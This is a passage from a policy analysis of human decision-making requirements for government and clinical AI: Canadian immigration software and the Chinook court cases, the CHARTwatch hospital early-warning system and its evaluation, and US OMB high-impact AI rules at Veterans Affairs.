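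IRCC says its officers base final decisions entirely on manual review. In a routine case, though, the software has already approved the applicant's eligibility, so the officer mainly reviews admissibility. The officer can reopen eligibility if something in the file contradicts the approval, but has little reason to look for a problem.

IRCC also hides the system's rules and analysis from the officer to reduce automation bias. This may stop officers from adopting the software's reasoning, but they can still trust the approval itself, and they would have trouble explaining an eligibility finding they did not make. IRCC plans to compare the system's approvals with human decisions, which is a better way to check it for mistakes.

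The Ontario Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice* goes further than IRCC's account and says that software may now generate positive decisions in some categories without an officer's review, though this may refer only to the eligibility decision. It also cites Part 4.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act as the legal authority for automation. If Parliament has authorized the system, the argument that an official can't delegate a power to a machine is much weaker.

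There are good reasons to treat refusals differently from approvals. A refused student may have to leave the country and is entitled to reasons, whereas a student whom the software wrongly approves is not harmed and won't ask a court to review the decision. Routine approvals also depend on requirements that leave no discretion, while many refusals depend on a judgment about the person, such as whether a visitor will go home at the end of the stay.

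The arrangement still affects people whose applications the software does not approve. They wait longer. When IRCC announced the system, it gave an average processing time of 162 days for study-permit extensions. An officer who can tell that the software did not approve an application may also take this as a sign of a problem, so the software could influence a refusal without recommending one.

### Whether the officer made the decision

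Applicants have asked the Federal Court to overturn refusals because of the software officers used. Most of these cases are about Chinook, a Microsoft Excel tool that displays information from IRCC's case-management system. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports IRCC's position that Chinook does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions. But the tool does help with refusals by arranging details such as age and marital status in columns and offering ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt.

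The leading case is *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). According to Torkin Manes' *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions*, an officer at the Canadian embassy in Turkey refused a work permit to an entrepreneur who wanted to run a business in Canada. The applicant argued that artificial intelligence had produced the decision. The judge agreed that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The relevant questions were whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, and the judge thought a different approach would "elevate process over substance".

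The ruling is weak evidence about how officers use Chinook. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, notes that nobody explained to the court how the tool worked and that the government didn't rebut the applicant's claims about it. The judge therefore had little basis for determining how much the officer had relied on Chinook.

Two months later, the Federal Court (2023) decided the case of Afzal Raja, a 67-year-old who had run a restaurant in Iran for 30 years. Raja wanted to open another in Georgina, Ontario, and hire seven people. An officer doubted the sales estimates, noted that Raja had not secured a location, and was not satisfied that he would leave Canada when his permit ended. Raja argued that Chinook let officers process applications too quickly to assess them properly. The judge dismissed the case because Raja had no evidence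 connecting the tool to any unfairness in his application.

The officer had also mistakenly noted that Raja was not listed as a director of his company, although the articles of incorporation listed him. The judge considered this a minor error, partly because the officer had other reasons for the refusal. Raja had no way to show whether the mistake came from a hurried reading or from an ordinary lapse by someone who had read everything.

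Applicants have done better by challenging the reasons for a refusal. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases. The judge said these are acceptable only if the court can see that the officer considered the facts. He set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the same judge found that an officer had not properly considered a student's detailed study plan. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

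That warning could apply to any summary, including the one at Veterans Affairs. The requirement to read the whole file before refusing a claim protects the department against that risk, as long as staff follow the requirement.

*Mehrara* (2024) shows how little an applicant may be able to learn about the Chinook software. An officer found a self-employed 38-year-old's study plan illogical and refused a study permit. The judge set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with detailed evidence explaining the plan. But he rejected as speculation the argument that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, and did not require the government to hand over the officer's working notes or the Chinook spreadsheet. He did warn that systematically deleting what Chinook produces is not good practice. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that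 applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such tools, and that critics should turn to access-to-information requests and changes in the law.

Mavis Baker could point to the junior officer's notes as evidence of prejudice. A visa applicant who suspects software shaped the decision may have nothing similar, because the court wants evidence of how the tool affected the case and the government holds that evidence. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) identifies this burden of proof as the main unresolved problem. An applicant can meet it only when something goes visibly wrong. For example, the lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about refusal reasons with exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application.

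The judges' approach makes sense as a check on the result, because an applicant deserves a reasonable decision whatever tools the officer used. But it does not reliably show whether a person thought about the case. Stock phrases have been useful evidence because they often don't fit the facts. A language model could write reasons that refer to the applicant's study plan and answer each point, and an officer could sign them without reading the application. A judge who looked only at those reasons might find nothing wrong.

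### How the number of court cases has grown

Applicants brought about 6,400 immigration cases to the Federal Court in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to The Canadian Press (2026). Several immigration lawyers blame automation for part of the increase. Nalini Reddy said an officer refused her client a visitor visa because the client's family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. The client's partner is Canadian, but her children and the rest of her family are in the Philippines.

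The minister's office says that trained officers make every refusal after a full human review, and attributes the extra litigation to several causes, including record numbers of decisions. Both explanations could be partly right, and the number of cases isn't enough to tell, because it would rise with the number of refusals even if officers were as careful as before. It would help to know how the share of refusals that judges set aside has changed, and whether that share is higher where officers use Chinook.

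The backlog also makes it harder to correct a bad refusal. IRCC rated the effects of its study-permit system as reversible, partly because a refused student can go to the Federal Court. But the lawyer Andrew Koltun described a client who won there, received a second refusal that copied the first one's reasons, and went back to court. More than a year and a half later, the court had not scheduled a hearing. A student who waited that long could miss most of a program.

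### How often the directive requires a human decision

As of December 2026, published assessments put none of five employment-insurance and immigration systems at Level III or IV. The employment-insurance workload model is at Level I. The other four are at Level II: the similar recalculation project, the study-permit system, and two systems described in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. Those two handle applications from spouses and partners in Canada and visitor visa applications from overseas.

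Five systems are too few to show how common Level III is across the government. IRCC alone had published seven assessments by December 2023. The portal's listings give each assessment's title and release date but not its level, so a complete count would require opening every file. Other types of system, such as those used in policing, may score higher.

The directive doesn't require a human to make the final decision for any of these five systems, even though they are used in decisions about people's income and their right to live in Canada. IRCC keeps officers in charge of refusals by its own choice and to meet any requirements in other laws. The final-decision rule may therefore have little effect on some services where readers would most expect it to apply.

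The study-permit system isn't close to Level III either. Its raw impact score is 58, which is 34% of the 169 points on the current scale. Its mitigation score is 69, and the 15% deduction for safeguards lowers the impact score to 29%. With that deduction, the system would need a raw score of about 102 to reach Level III, which is 44 points more than it has. Letting the software refuse students would probably add some points, but the system could easily stay at Level II, where an officer isn't required to make the final decision.

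Departments will also have fewer people to review files. Pringle (2026) reports in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the federal budget of November 2026 provides $1 billion for AI in departments and services, while the government remains on course to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. If a benefits office lost a tenth of its staff and received the same number of claims, each remaining employee would have to handle about 11% more. Software might save enough time to make up for that, but reading a veteran's entire medical file before refusing a claim is slow, and a manager with a growing backlog would have a reason to shorten that step.

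## Canadian hospitals: clinical AI outside the directive

A federal department employee who decides a veteran's disability claim has to follow the Treasury Board's directive. The doctor who treats the veteran's back injury usually works in a provincial health system, and can use software to help choose a treatment without anyone assigning that software an impact level.

### Why the directive does not reach hospitals

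Canada's constitution gives the provinces power over hospitals, and the provinces also regulate doctors and nurses. The directive binds only federal departments, so it doesn't apply to a hospital in Toronto or Montreal.

Most treatment decisions would probably fall outside the directive even in a federal hospital, because it covers only administrative decisions. A doctor who suggests an antibiotic offers care that the patient may refuse, and normally exercises no legal power over the patient. None of the examples in the Government of Canada's guide concerns treatment. The closest is granting market authorization for a drug, so the directive could cover software that helps federal officials approve a medicine but not software that helps a hospital doctor prescribe it.

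Some clinical decisions do use legal power. An Ontario doctor who signs a certificate to hold someone in a psychiatric ward takes away that person's liberty under a statute. But the statute and the hospital are both provincial, so the federal directive doesn't apply.

The directive could apply to a few federal health services. Indigenous Services Canada runs nursing stations in remote First Nations communities and pays for drugs, dental care and medical travel. The Correctional Service of Canada treats people in federal prisons. Veterans Affairs pays for some care for veterans, and IRCC pays for some care for refugees. The directive does not cover the Canadian Armed Forces, which treat their own members.

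The directive would apply most clearly to decisions about coverage, such as whether a program pays for a patient's flight to a specialist. A tool that ranked prisoners by how urgently they needed a doctor would be harder to classify. It would support a clinical judgment, but a low ranking could also affect a legal right, because federal law entitles prisoners to essential health care and they can't go to another clinic.

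### What governs a hospital's software

Health Canada, the federal department that licenses drugs and medical devices, regulates some clinical software as a device. It sorts devices into four risk classes, which are separate from the directive's four impact levels, and manufacturers need a licence to sell anything above the lowest class. In guidance published in February 2025, Health Canada asks makers of machine-learning devices to describe their training data, show how well the device works for different groups of patients and plan how they will monitor it. The department can also approve planned changes in advance, so the maker doesn't have to submit a new application for each one.

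Health Canada does not require a licence for certain programs that only support a clinician's judgment and do not analyse medical images or signals. This exclusion nearly reverses the logic of the directive, which requires a human decision when the risk score is high. Here, the presence of a human decision-maker can lead to less regulation. The licensing rules also focus on selling and importing devices, so it is less clear how they apply to a program that a hospital writes for its own wards.

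A federal bill that would have regulated high-impact AI more broadly died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session.

Ontario passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act in November 2024. The act can apply to hospitals, and it allows the province to require that they publish information about their AI systems, manage the risks and have a person oversee the systems' use. Regulations must specify which organizations and uses it covers. The act's cyber-security provisions began to take effect in January 2025, but its AI provisions did not, and they impose no duty on hospitals until the province brings them into force and writes the regulations. Requiring human oversight is also less strict than requiring a human to make the final decision, since someone who reads a monthly report on a system could arguably provide oversight.

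Since September 2023, a Quebec public body that uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing has had to inform the person. If asked, it must also explain the main reasons and factors behind the decision, and the person can put their case to an employee who can review it. A health information law that took effect in 2024 contains a similar rule for health institutions. But a doctor who reads a score and then chooses a treatment has not made a decision based exclusively on automated processing, so most clinical decision support is outside the Quebec rule.

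For most hospital tools, the main safeguard is the clinician's ordinary professional duty. The provincial colleges that license and discipline doctors advise them that they remain accountable for the care they give using AI. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in lawsuits and complaints, tells its members to treat AI output as an aid and use their own judgment. Hospitals can also adopt voluntary guidance, such as a free governance framework from T-CAIREM, a University of Toronto centre for AI in medicine.

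This amounts to a final-decision rule for nearly all of medicine, whatever the stakes, but it applies to the doctor rather than the system. A college can discipline a doctor who follows bad advice from software, but has no power over the company or the data scientists who built the software.

### How CHARTwatch works

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced an early-warning system called CHARTwatch in 2020 on its general internal medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. The software predicts which patients will die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hospital built and deployed it.

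Every hour, CHARTwatch collects each patient's age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results. It groups the measurements into six-hour windows and calculates a score for each window. It also uses the change in the score during the stay and the time since staff last took each measurement. It then classifies the patient as high, medium or low risk.

The hospital's records contained mistakes, such as a body temperature of 700°C, so the developers limited extreme values. They also ran the software for months without showing clinicians the results. During that trial, they found problems with the database connections and stopped using medication records and nurses' notes. Removing this data did not make the predictions less accurate.

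When a patient becomes high-risk, the software pages the nurse in charge of the shift and the medical team's phone, which a resident (a doctor in specialist training) usually carries. The message names the patient, gives the warning and links to the care protocol, but it doesn't explain why the patient's risk is high.

The protocol requires nurses to measure vital signs every four hours. In *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients*, Unity Health Toronto, the network that runs St. Michael's, quotes a doctor who describes a stronger response, in which senior staff assess the patient right away and nurses check every one to two hours. By the developers' measure, staff followed the schedule for vital signs after an average of 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% in the winter of 2021–22. This helps show whether nurses responded, but not whether a doctor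 reconsidered the treatment.

CHARTwatch limits its alerts so that staff don't start ignoring them. After an alert, it waits at least 48 hours before sending another for the same patient, and does so only if the patient has left the high-risk group and returned to it. Since March 2022, it has sent at most five alerts per patient. On average, it sent 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients.

Of the patients who triggered an alert, 26% died or went to intensive care. That is nearly three apparent false alarms for each correct one, although clinicians had asked for no more than two. Some of the apparent false alarms may have led to prompt treatment that kept the patient out of intensive care. This also makes the model hard to retrain. If the developers counted every patient who recovered as a false alarm, the new model could fail to flag the kind of patients the alerts had helped.

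### What the evaluation found

Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared patients on the ward between November 2020 and June 2022 with those admitted between November 2016 and June 2020. They weighted the data to make the two groups more alike. They also calculated afterwards which patients in the cardiology, respirology and nephrology units, where staff received no alerts, would have triggered one. The main outcome was death in hospital among patients not in palliative care.

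| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients on the ward | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| High-risk patients on the ward | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| All patients in the other units | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| High-risk patients in the other units | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

A relative risk of 0.74 means the risk of death was 26% lower after the hospital introduced CHARTwatch. The ward admitted 4,023 patients in that period, so the difference is about 20 deaths over 19 months. The confidence interval reaches 1.00, which would mean no difference.

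The two periods differed in many other ways, most obviously because of COVID-19, so Verma and colleagues also compared the change on the ward with the change in the other units, which should cancel out anything that affected the whole hospital. This gave a relative risk of 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.24, so the true effect could be anything from a halving of deaths to an increase of nearly a quarter. In its headline, the hospital credits the tool with reducing deaths by 26%, but the study found only an association, and its best test of whether the tool caused the reduction was inconclusive.

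The SGEM (2024), a podcast that reviews emergency medicine research, calculates that reclassifying the outcomes of just seven patients would have made the main result statistically insignificant. It adds that staff may work differently when they know they are being studied. Four of the study's authors helped invent CHARTwatch and may acquire shares in Signal 1, the company that bought it. Although the podcast's guest was not independent either, since he directs AI commercialization at Unity Health, the review doubts that the evidence is strong enough for an emergency department to adopt the tool.

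Fewer non-palliative deaths would not necessarily mean that CHARTwatch prevented deaths. The system emails the palliative care team a daily list of patients who have become high-risk for the first time, and the team asks the patients' doctors whether a consultation would help. If more dying patients moved to palliative care as a result, non-palliative deaths would fall even if nobody lived longer. That may still be better care. Comparing all deaths, including palliative ones, would help distinguish this effect from preventing deaths.

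Unity Health Toronto's *Innovating care experience with artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that cardiac-arrest calls have fallen significantly at St. Joseph's, another of the network's hospitals, since staff began using CHARTwatch there in January 2024. There was no comparison group, so this adds little to the earlier study.

Another early-warning system, based on nurses' notes, has better evidence. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in which investigators randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This makes it more plausible that CHARTwatch helps too, but the trial's system relied on the kind of information that CHARTwatch's developers dropped. Ontario hospitals are now starting a randomized trial of a different prediction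 tool. Unity Health Toronto (2026) reports that the trial will cover about 15,000 patients in 13 hospitals and aims to prevent delirium.

### Level III duties on a hospital ward

The Government of Canada publishes its impact questionnaire under an open licence, so a hospital could use it voluntarily. Suppose one did and CHARTwatch was rated Level III.

The hospital could easily meet several of the duties. All new nurses on the ward and about 100 residents a year learn to use CHARTwatch, which satisfies most of the requirement for recurring training. The hospital also has a contingency plan, which the 2023 version of the directive requires at Level III, and the system was unavailable for only 52.5 of its first 14,016 hours. A hospital's chief executive could approve the system, as a deputy head does in a government department.

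The assessment and expert review would need some changes to suit hospitals. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments to publish an assessment before launch and update it on a schedule. St. Michael's tested the software silently before launch, and a committee of clinicians and data scientists has monitored it since, at first weekly and later monthly. This testing and monitoring probably reveal more about the software's accuracy than a questionnaire would. But patients can't look up a risk score, and much of the published evidence appeared after the system was already in use. The developers concluded that their work met all ten guiding principles that Health Canada issued with the American and British regulators, though an outside reviewer might have been stricter.

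The directive's duties to notify and explain fit hospital care badly. A department must tell people in advance that it uses automation and explain the software's part in any refusal, but a patient on the ward has not applied for anything that could be refused. After consulting patients and families, the developers concluded that doctors should discuss a prediction when it was clinically appropriate. This is sensible, because telling patients they are at high risk of death could frighten them without helping them. The hospital could still tell every patient on admission that it uses the software. Explaining a particular score would be harder, since it depends on how about 100 inputs interact.

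Hospitals could record overrides, but they would need a new definition of the term. A doctor who examines a patient after an alert and finds them stable has in effect overridden the software, but measuring vital signs doesn't capture this. The doctor would have to record the disagreement, and someone would have to check later what happened to the patient.

The requirement that a human make the final decision seems to fit best, because CHARTwatch never orders a treatment. But the rule protects a patient less than it protects an applicant for a benefit. An officer must act before a benefit is refused, whereas a patient may get worse if no doctor acts on an alert. Treatment also involves many decisions by different people over several days, and none is obviously the final one.

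For an alert, it may even be better to remove one of the human decisions. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of software that automatically calls a hospital's emergency response team. After the hospital introduced it, the team responded to more calls and fewer patients died. As with CHARTwatch, this association doesn't prove that the software caused the improvement. The team still decided what to do for each patient, but nobody on the ward had to decide whether to call them. Requiring a doctor to approve each call could cause dangerous delays.

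### Patients without an alert

Clinicians make a decision about each patient who triggers an alert, but the software doesn't prompt them to reconsider the others. Of the patients who died or went to intensive care between August 2020 and March 2022, 56.5% had been in the high-risk group at some point in their stay. The other 43.5% had never met the condition for an alert, because their highest risk level was medium (41.9%) or low (1.6%).

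Pou-Prom and colleagues point out that the high- and medium-risk groups together include nearly all of these patients. Doctors can see the medium-risk label in the software they use to organize their work, but it doesn't trigger a page. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these patients but would also cause more false alarms, which staff might learn to ignore.

Doctors and nurses still examine patients who haven't triggered an alert, and often notice problems that software misses. Before the hospital introduced CHARTwatch, Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues asked 172 clinicians which of their own patients were likely to die or need intensive care. *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (2023) compares their answers with an earlier model's predictions. The clinicians identified about a third of the patients who deteriorated, the model about a quarter,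 and the two together 49%.

The clinicians and the model flagged largely different patients as high-risk. Of about 88 patients flagged by either, only 11 were flagged by both. About 27% of the patients flagged only by clinicians went on to die or need intensive care. The ward could lose much of the benefit of combining the two if clinicians became less watchful whenever the model sent no alert.

There is some evidence that this can happen. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, interviewed 16 nurses at a British hospital about a simpler early-warning score and identified junior nurses' over-reliance on it as a risk. Interviews with so few people can't show how common the problem is, and the nurses at St. Michael's use a different system. The evaluation there found no rise in deaths among all patients on the ward, which is reassuring about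 the overall effect, but a benefit to patients with alerts could have offset some harm to the rest.

The risk groups also affect how the ward assigns its nurses. Twice a day, the nurse in charge receives a list of every patient's risk group and tries to give the high-risk patients to more experienced or skilled nurses. This is a good use of limited staff if the predictions are right. But a patient the software wrongly rates as low-risk may get a less experienced nurse, who could be less likely to notice the mistake.

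A final-decision rule that applied only to alerts would not help that patient. The software scores about 84 patients every hour, so if the rule applied to every score, clinicians would have to review about 2,000 a day, more than anyone could review carefully. A hospital could instead have a senior clinician examine a few randomly chosen patients who haven't triggered an alert, and investigate every case in which a patient without an alert dies or goes to intensive care. Employment and Social Development Canada already randomly checks benefit files that its software closes.

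### Who takes the blame

When a patient dies after an alert, the hospital can find out when the software sent the page and who was carrying the phone. Suppose a resident gets a page at three in the morning while treating two other patients. Most alerts don't lead to an emergency, so the resident finishes with those two first and arrives to find the third in cardiac arrest. An investigator will easily see the resident's delay, but it takes more work to find out whether the hospital had enough doctors on duty, or whether a committee chose a threshold that produced too many false alarms.

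In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even when that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the organization behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators received much of the blame although a misleading indicator light had made them think an open valve was closed.

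In their 2023 law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers should specify what the human is there to do. Lawmakers may want a human to correct errors, slow down a process, treat people with dignity or take responsibility for the result, and someone who can do one of these jobs may be unable to do another. Making a medical resident responsible for the result doesn't give them time to examine three patients at once. They therefore also want lawmakers to regulate the person and the software as a single system, including the working conditions.

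Patients benefit from having a doctor who is clearly responsible for them. A doctor who can't blame the software has a strong reason to check it. If something goes wrong, the patient knows whom to complain about, and the Canadian Medical Protective Association can pay compensation on the doctor's behalf. Without a responsible doctor, the patient might have to prove that a model was defective, using evidence held by the hospital or a company. Visa applicants who challenged Chinook in the Federal Court mostly failed for lack of that kind of evidence. Even in an ordinary negligence case, a patient generally has to prove that proper care would probably have prevented the harm, which is difficult for someone who was already very ill.

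This is a convincing reason not to let doctors avoid responsibility by blaming software, but it doesn't show that they alone should be responsible. A doctor can decide whether to examine a patient but can't change the model and usually can't control staffing. Canadian hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of their employees, including nurses. But an Ontario appeal court held in 1980 that a hospital was not liable for the negligence of a specialist who was not its employee, and many hospital doctors are still independent. A patient can sue the hospital for its own failures, such as an unsafe system for responding to alerts, but would need to find out how that system worked.

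Responsibility is hardest to assign when the software gave no alert. A doctor who ignores obvious signs of illness because the screen shows "low risk" has failed the patient. If the signs were subtle, and the hospital had assigned an inexperienced nurse because of the software's rating, the hospital should bear much of the responsibility. The family might never find out that the rating had affected who was looking after the patient.

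## United States federal agencies: high-impact AI and veterans' hospitals

The United States Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 medical centres for military veterans, so the government's rules for federal AI apply to doctors and nurses as well as benefits officers. The VA must follow the AI policy of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, much as the Treasury Board does in Canada.

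The current policy is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21. It covers new and existing AI but not national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its rules on risk. The White House list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 includes none that amends or replaces it. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added conditions for language models and left the earlier requirements in force.

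### What counts as high-impact

A use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's civil rights, their health and safety, and their access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. The only two categories are high-impact and not high-impact.

OMB presumes that AI uses in 15 categories are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the agency's actions. The medical category covers the medical functions of devices; the diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment of patients; and the allocation of care under public insurance. Other categories include risk assessments of visa applicants, decisions about benefits, and federal hiring.

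An agency official can decide that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact, but must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. That officer can later reverse the decision and apply the safeguards. Canada's directive has no comparable procedure.

OMB's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, separated AI that affected rights from AI that affected safety. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) finds that the policy that replaced it drops the duty to give the public notice in plain language and the option for people to opt out of some AI decisions. It also exempts small, temporary pilot projects from the full safeguards. Losing the opt-out matters most for a right to a human decision, because people can appeal only after the software has affected the result.

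### Oversight without a final-decision rule

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI. They must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor its performance, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The official is then answerable for the system but doesn't have to look at individual cases.

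Agencies must provide human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", and a fail-safe where practicable. They don't have to let a person make the final decision. OMB explains in a footnote that a safety mechanism may have to act immediately to prevent harm, making it impractical to wait for human approval. The software that automatically calls a hospital's emergency response team is a good example.

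That flexibility makes sense in an emergency, but it also applies to decisions that could wait. An agency that judged monitoring and appeals to be suitable oversight could let software refuse a benefit without violating M-25-21, although other laws might forbid it.

| | Canada's directive | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A questionnaire score gives one of four levels | Officials decide whether each use is high-impact |
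| Decisions covered | Administrative decisions | Decisions and actions, including medical treatment |
| Software that only advises an official | Covered | High-impact only if the output is a principal basis for the decision |
| Human role | Final decision at Levels III and IV | Oversight suited to the use |
| Who can excuse an agency from a requirement | A government-wide board | The agency's own chief AI officer |

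The American test gives more weight than Canada's score to possible effects on people. The Canadian model that closes employment-insurance files is rated Level I, but a similar American system would probably be high-impact because it affects people's income and no officer looks at most of the files it closes.

Canada requires an official to make the final decision when a system scores high, whereas a United States agency can argue that its software is not high-impact because an official already makes the decision. If the software is not high-impact, none of the seven practices is mandatory.

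### When a reviewer takes a system out of the category

OMB tries to prevent agencies from avoiding the high-impact label too easily. Under its memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But OMB also accepts that software can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it, and gives no test for telling the difference.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal hiring policy, proposed a test on 27 August 2026 for whether AI output is a principal basis for a hiring decision. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises agencies that the output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials approve the software's output without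 examining the underlying record, or merely repeat its reasons for rejecting an applicant.

This is a better test than looking for a signature, and close to what a final-decision rule needs to work. OPM also wants agencies to check accuracy by sampling, particularly where the software could remove an applicant from consideration. But the main evidence of independent review is the official's file notes, and convincing notes don't prove that anyone read the file, as with Canadian visa refusals. Once an agency decides that a use isn't high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires the monitoring that might show that officials have stopped reading applications.

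In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, points out that the exemption could extend far enough to let software assess a candidate, summarize the application and recommend a result without the minimum safeguards. OPM answers that the official would still have to reach an independent conclusion.

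Agencies already differ widely in how they use the category. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rated two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* VA rated 59% of its uses as high-impact. HHS mostly funds and regulates care instead of providing it, which may explain part of the gap. But HHS also decided that 13 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not. One of them, which HHS had rated as safety-impacting the year before, extracts information from notices about children separated from their parents. HHS reasoned that the tool only extracts data and is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be correct, but an error in the extracted data could still delay the search for a parent.

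### Waivers and the 2026 deadline

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system only after finding, in a written risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must make this decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that the waiver is still justified. The agency must publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

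Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. This is stricter than Canada's directive, which sets no fixed penalty. But an agency could also meet the deadline by reclassifying a tool as not high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy reclassified two tools, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and that several other departments had posted no update.

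Waivers were rare. The same article describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document-search tool that it didn't consider high-impact. Agencies that can reclassify a system have less need for waivers, so a low number is not strong evidence that they are complying.

The Department of Homeland Security has since let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, under an October policy described in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). This discretion is much wider than under M-25-21, which allows waivers only of its risk requirements, for a specific system and on the grounds it lists.

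### What Veterans Affairs reported

VA listed 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory and classified 215 of them as high-impact, according to the Air Force Times. The total includes software for benefits and records, so the number of clinical uses is lower. Many of the clinical uses are ordinary medical devices. In Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025), a spokesperson said that a large proportion of the previous year's uses were AI devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

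VA had deployed only 138 of the 367 AI uses on the list, according to MeriTalk. It was piloting 21, was developing or buying 136, and had retired 72. By the April deadline, 90 of the deployed uses were high-impact, including software that helps clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. VA told FedScoop that it had complied, and it filled in the inventory's compliance fields for all 90. It retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to development, which exempted them from the requirements. FedScoop mentions no waiver at VA.

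These are VA's own reports, and in September 2025 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said VA had still not carried out a recommendation to update its inventory. Unlike Canada's November 2024 draft, M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to record every override. VA could therefore report human oversight for all 90 uses without knowing how often its clinicians disagree with the software.

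### How a clinician acts on REACH VET

VA introduced a suicide-risk model called REACH VET in 2017. Each month, the model uses health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying by suicide, and flags the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk at each medical centre. A coordinator there passes each name to a clinician who treats the veteran, usually in mental health or primary care.

The clinician reviews the veteran's record and current treatment, then decides what to do. They might call the veteran, arrange an earlier appointment, or help write a safety plan, which lists warning signs and people to contact in a crisis. They may also conclude that the current treatment is right. Nextgov's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports VA's position that staff always make the decisions about care.

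In 2021, the VA researcher John McCarthy and colleagues published an evaluation of the program in *JAMA Network Open*. After the program began, flagged veterans attended more outpatient appointments, more of them had new safety plans, and they had fewer recorded suicide attempts than expected from the comparison groups. The researchers found no significant difference in deaths by suicide, but such deaths are rare even in a high-risk group, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The study also evaluated the program as a whole, so it can't show whether the benefit came from choosing the right veterans or from giving them more attention.

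A REACH VET flag gives the clinician time to think, unlike an overnight CHARTwatch page. But the model alone selects which veterans get the extra review. Under OPM's reasoning, VA could argue that the clinician's examination justifies the treatment, so the model is not a principal basis for it, but that argument doesn't work for the selection. Flagging one patient in a thousand will also miss most of the veterans who die by suicide, so their clinicians still need to recognize the danger without a flag. Langevin warns that missed cases could damage veterans' trust in the program and in VA's other uses of AI.

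### Chat tools that no one had classified

VA also gives its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they can use with patient information. VA did not rate either tool as high-impact. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's independent inspector general (VA OIG), examined how clinicians use them.

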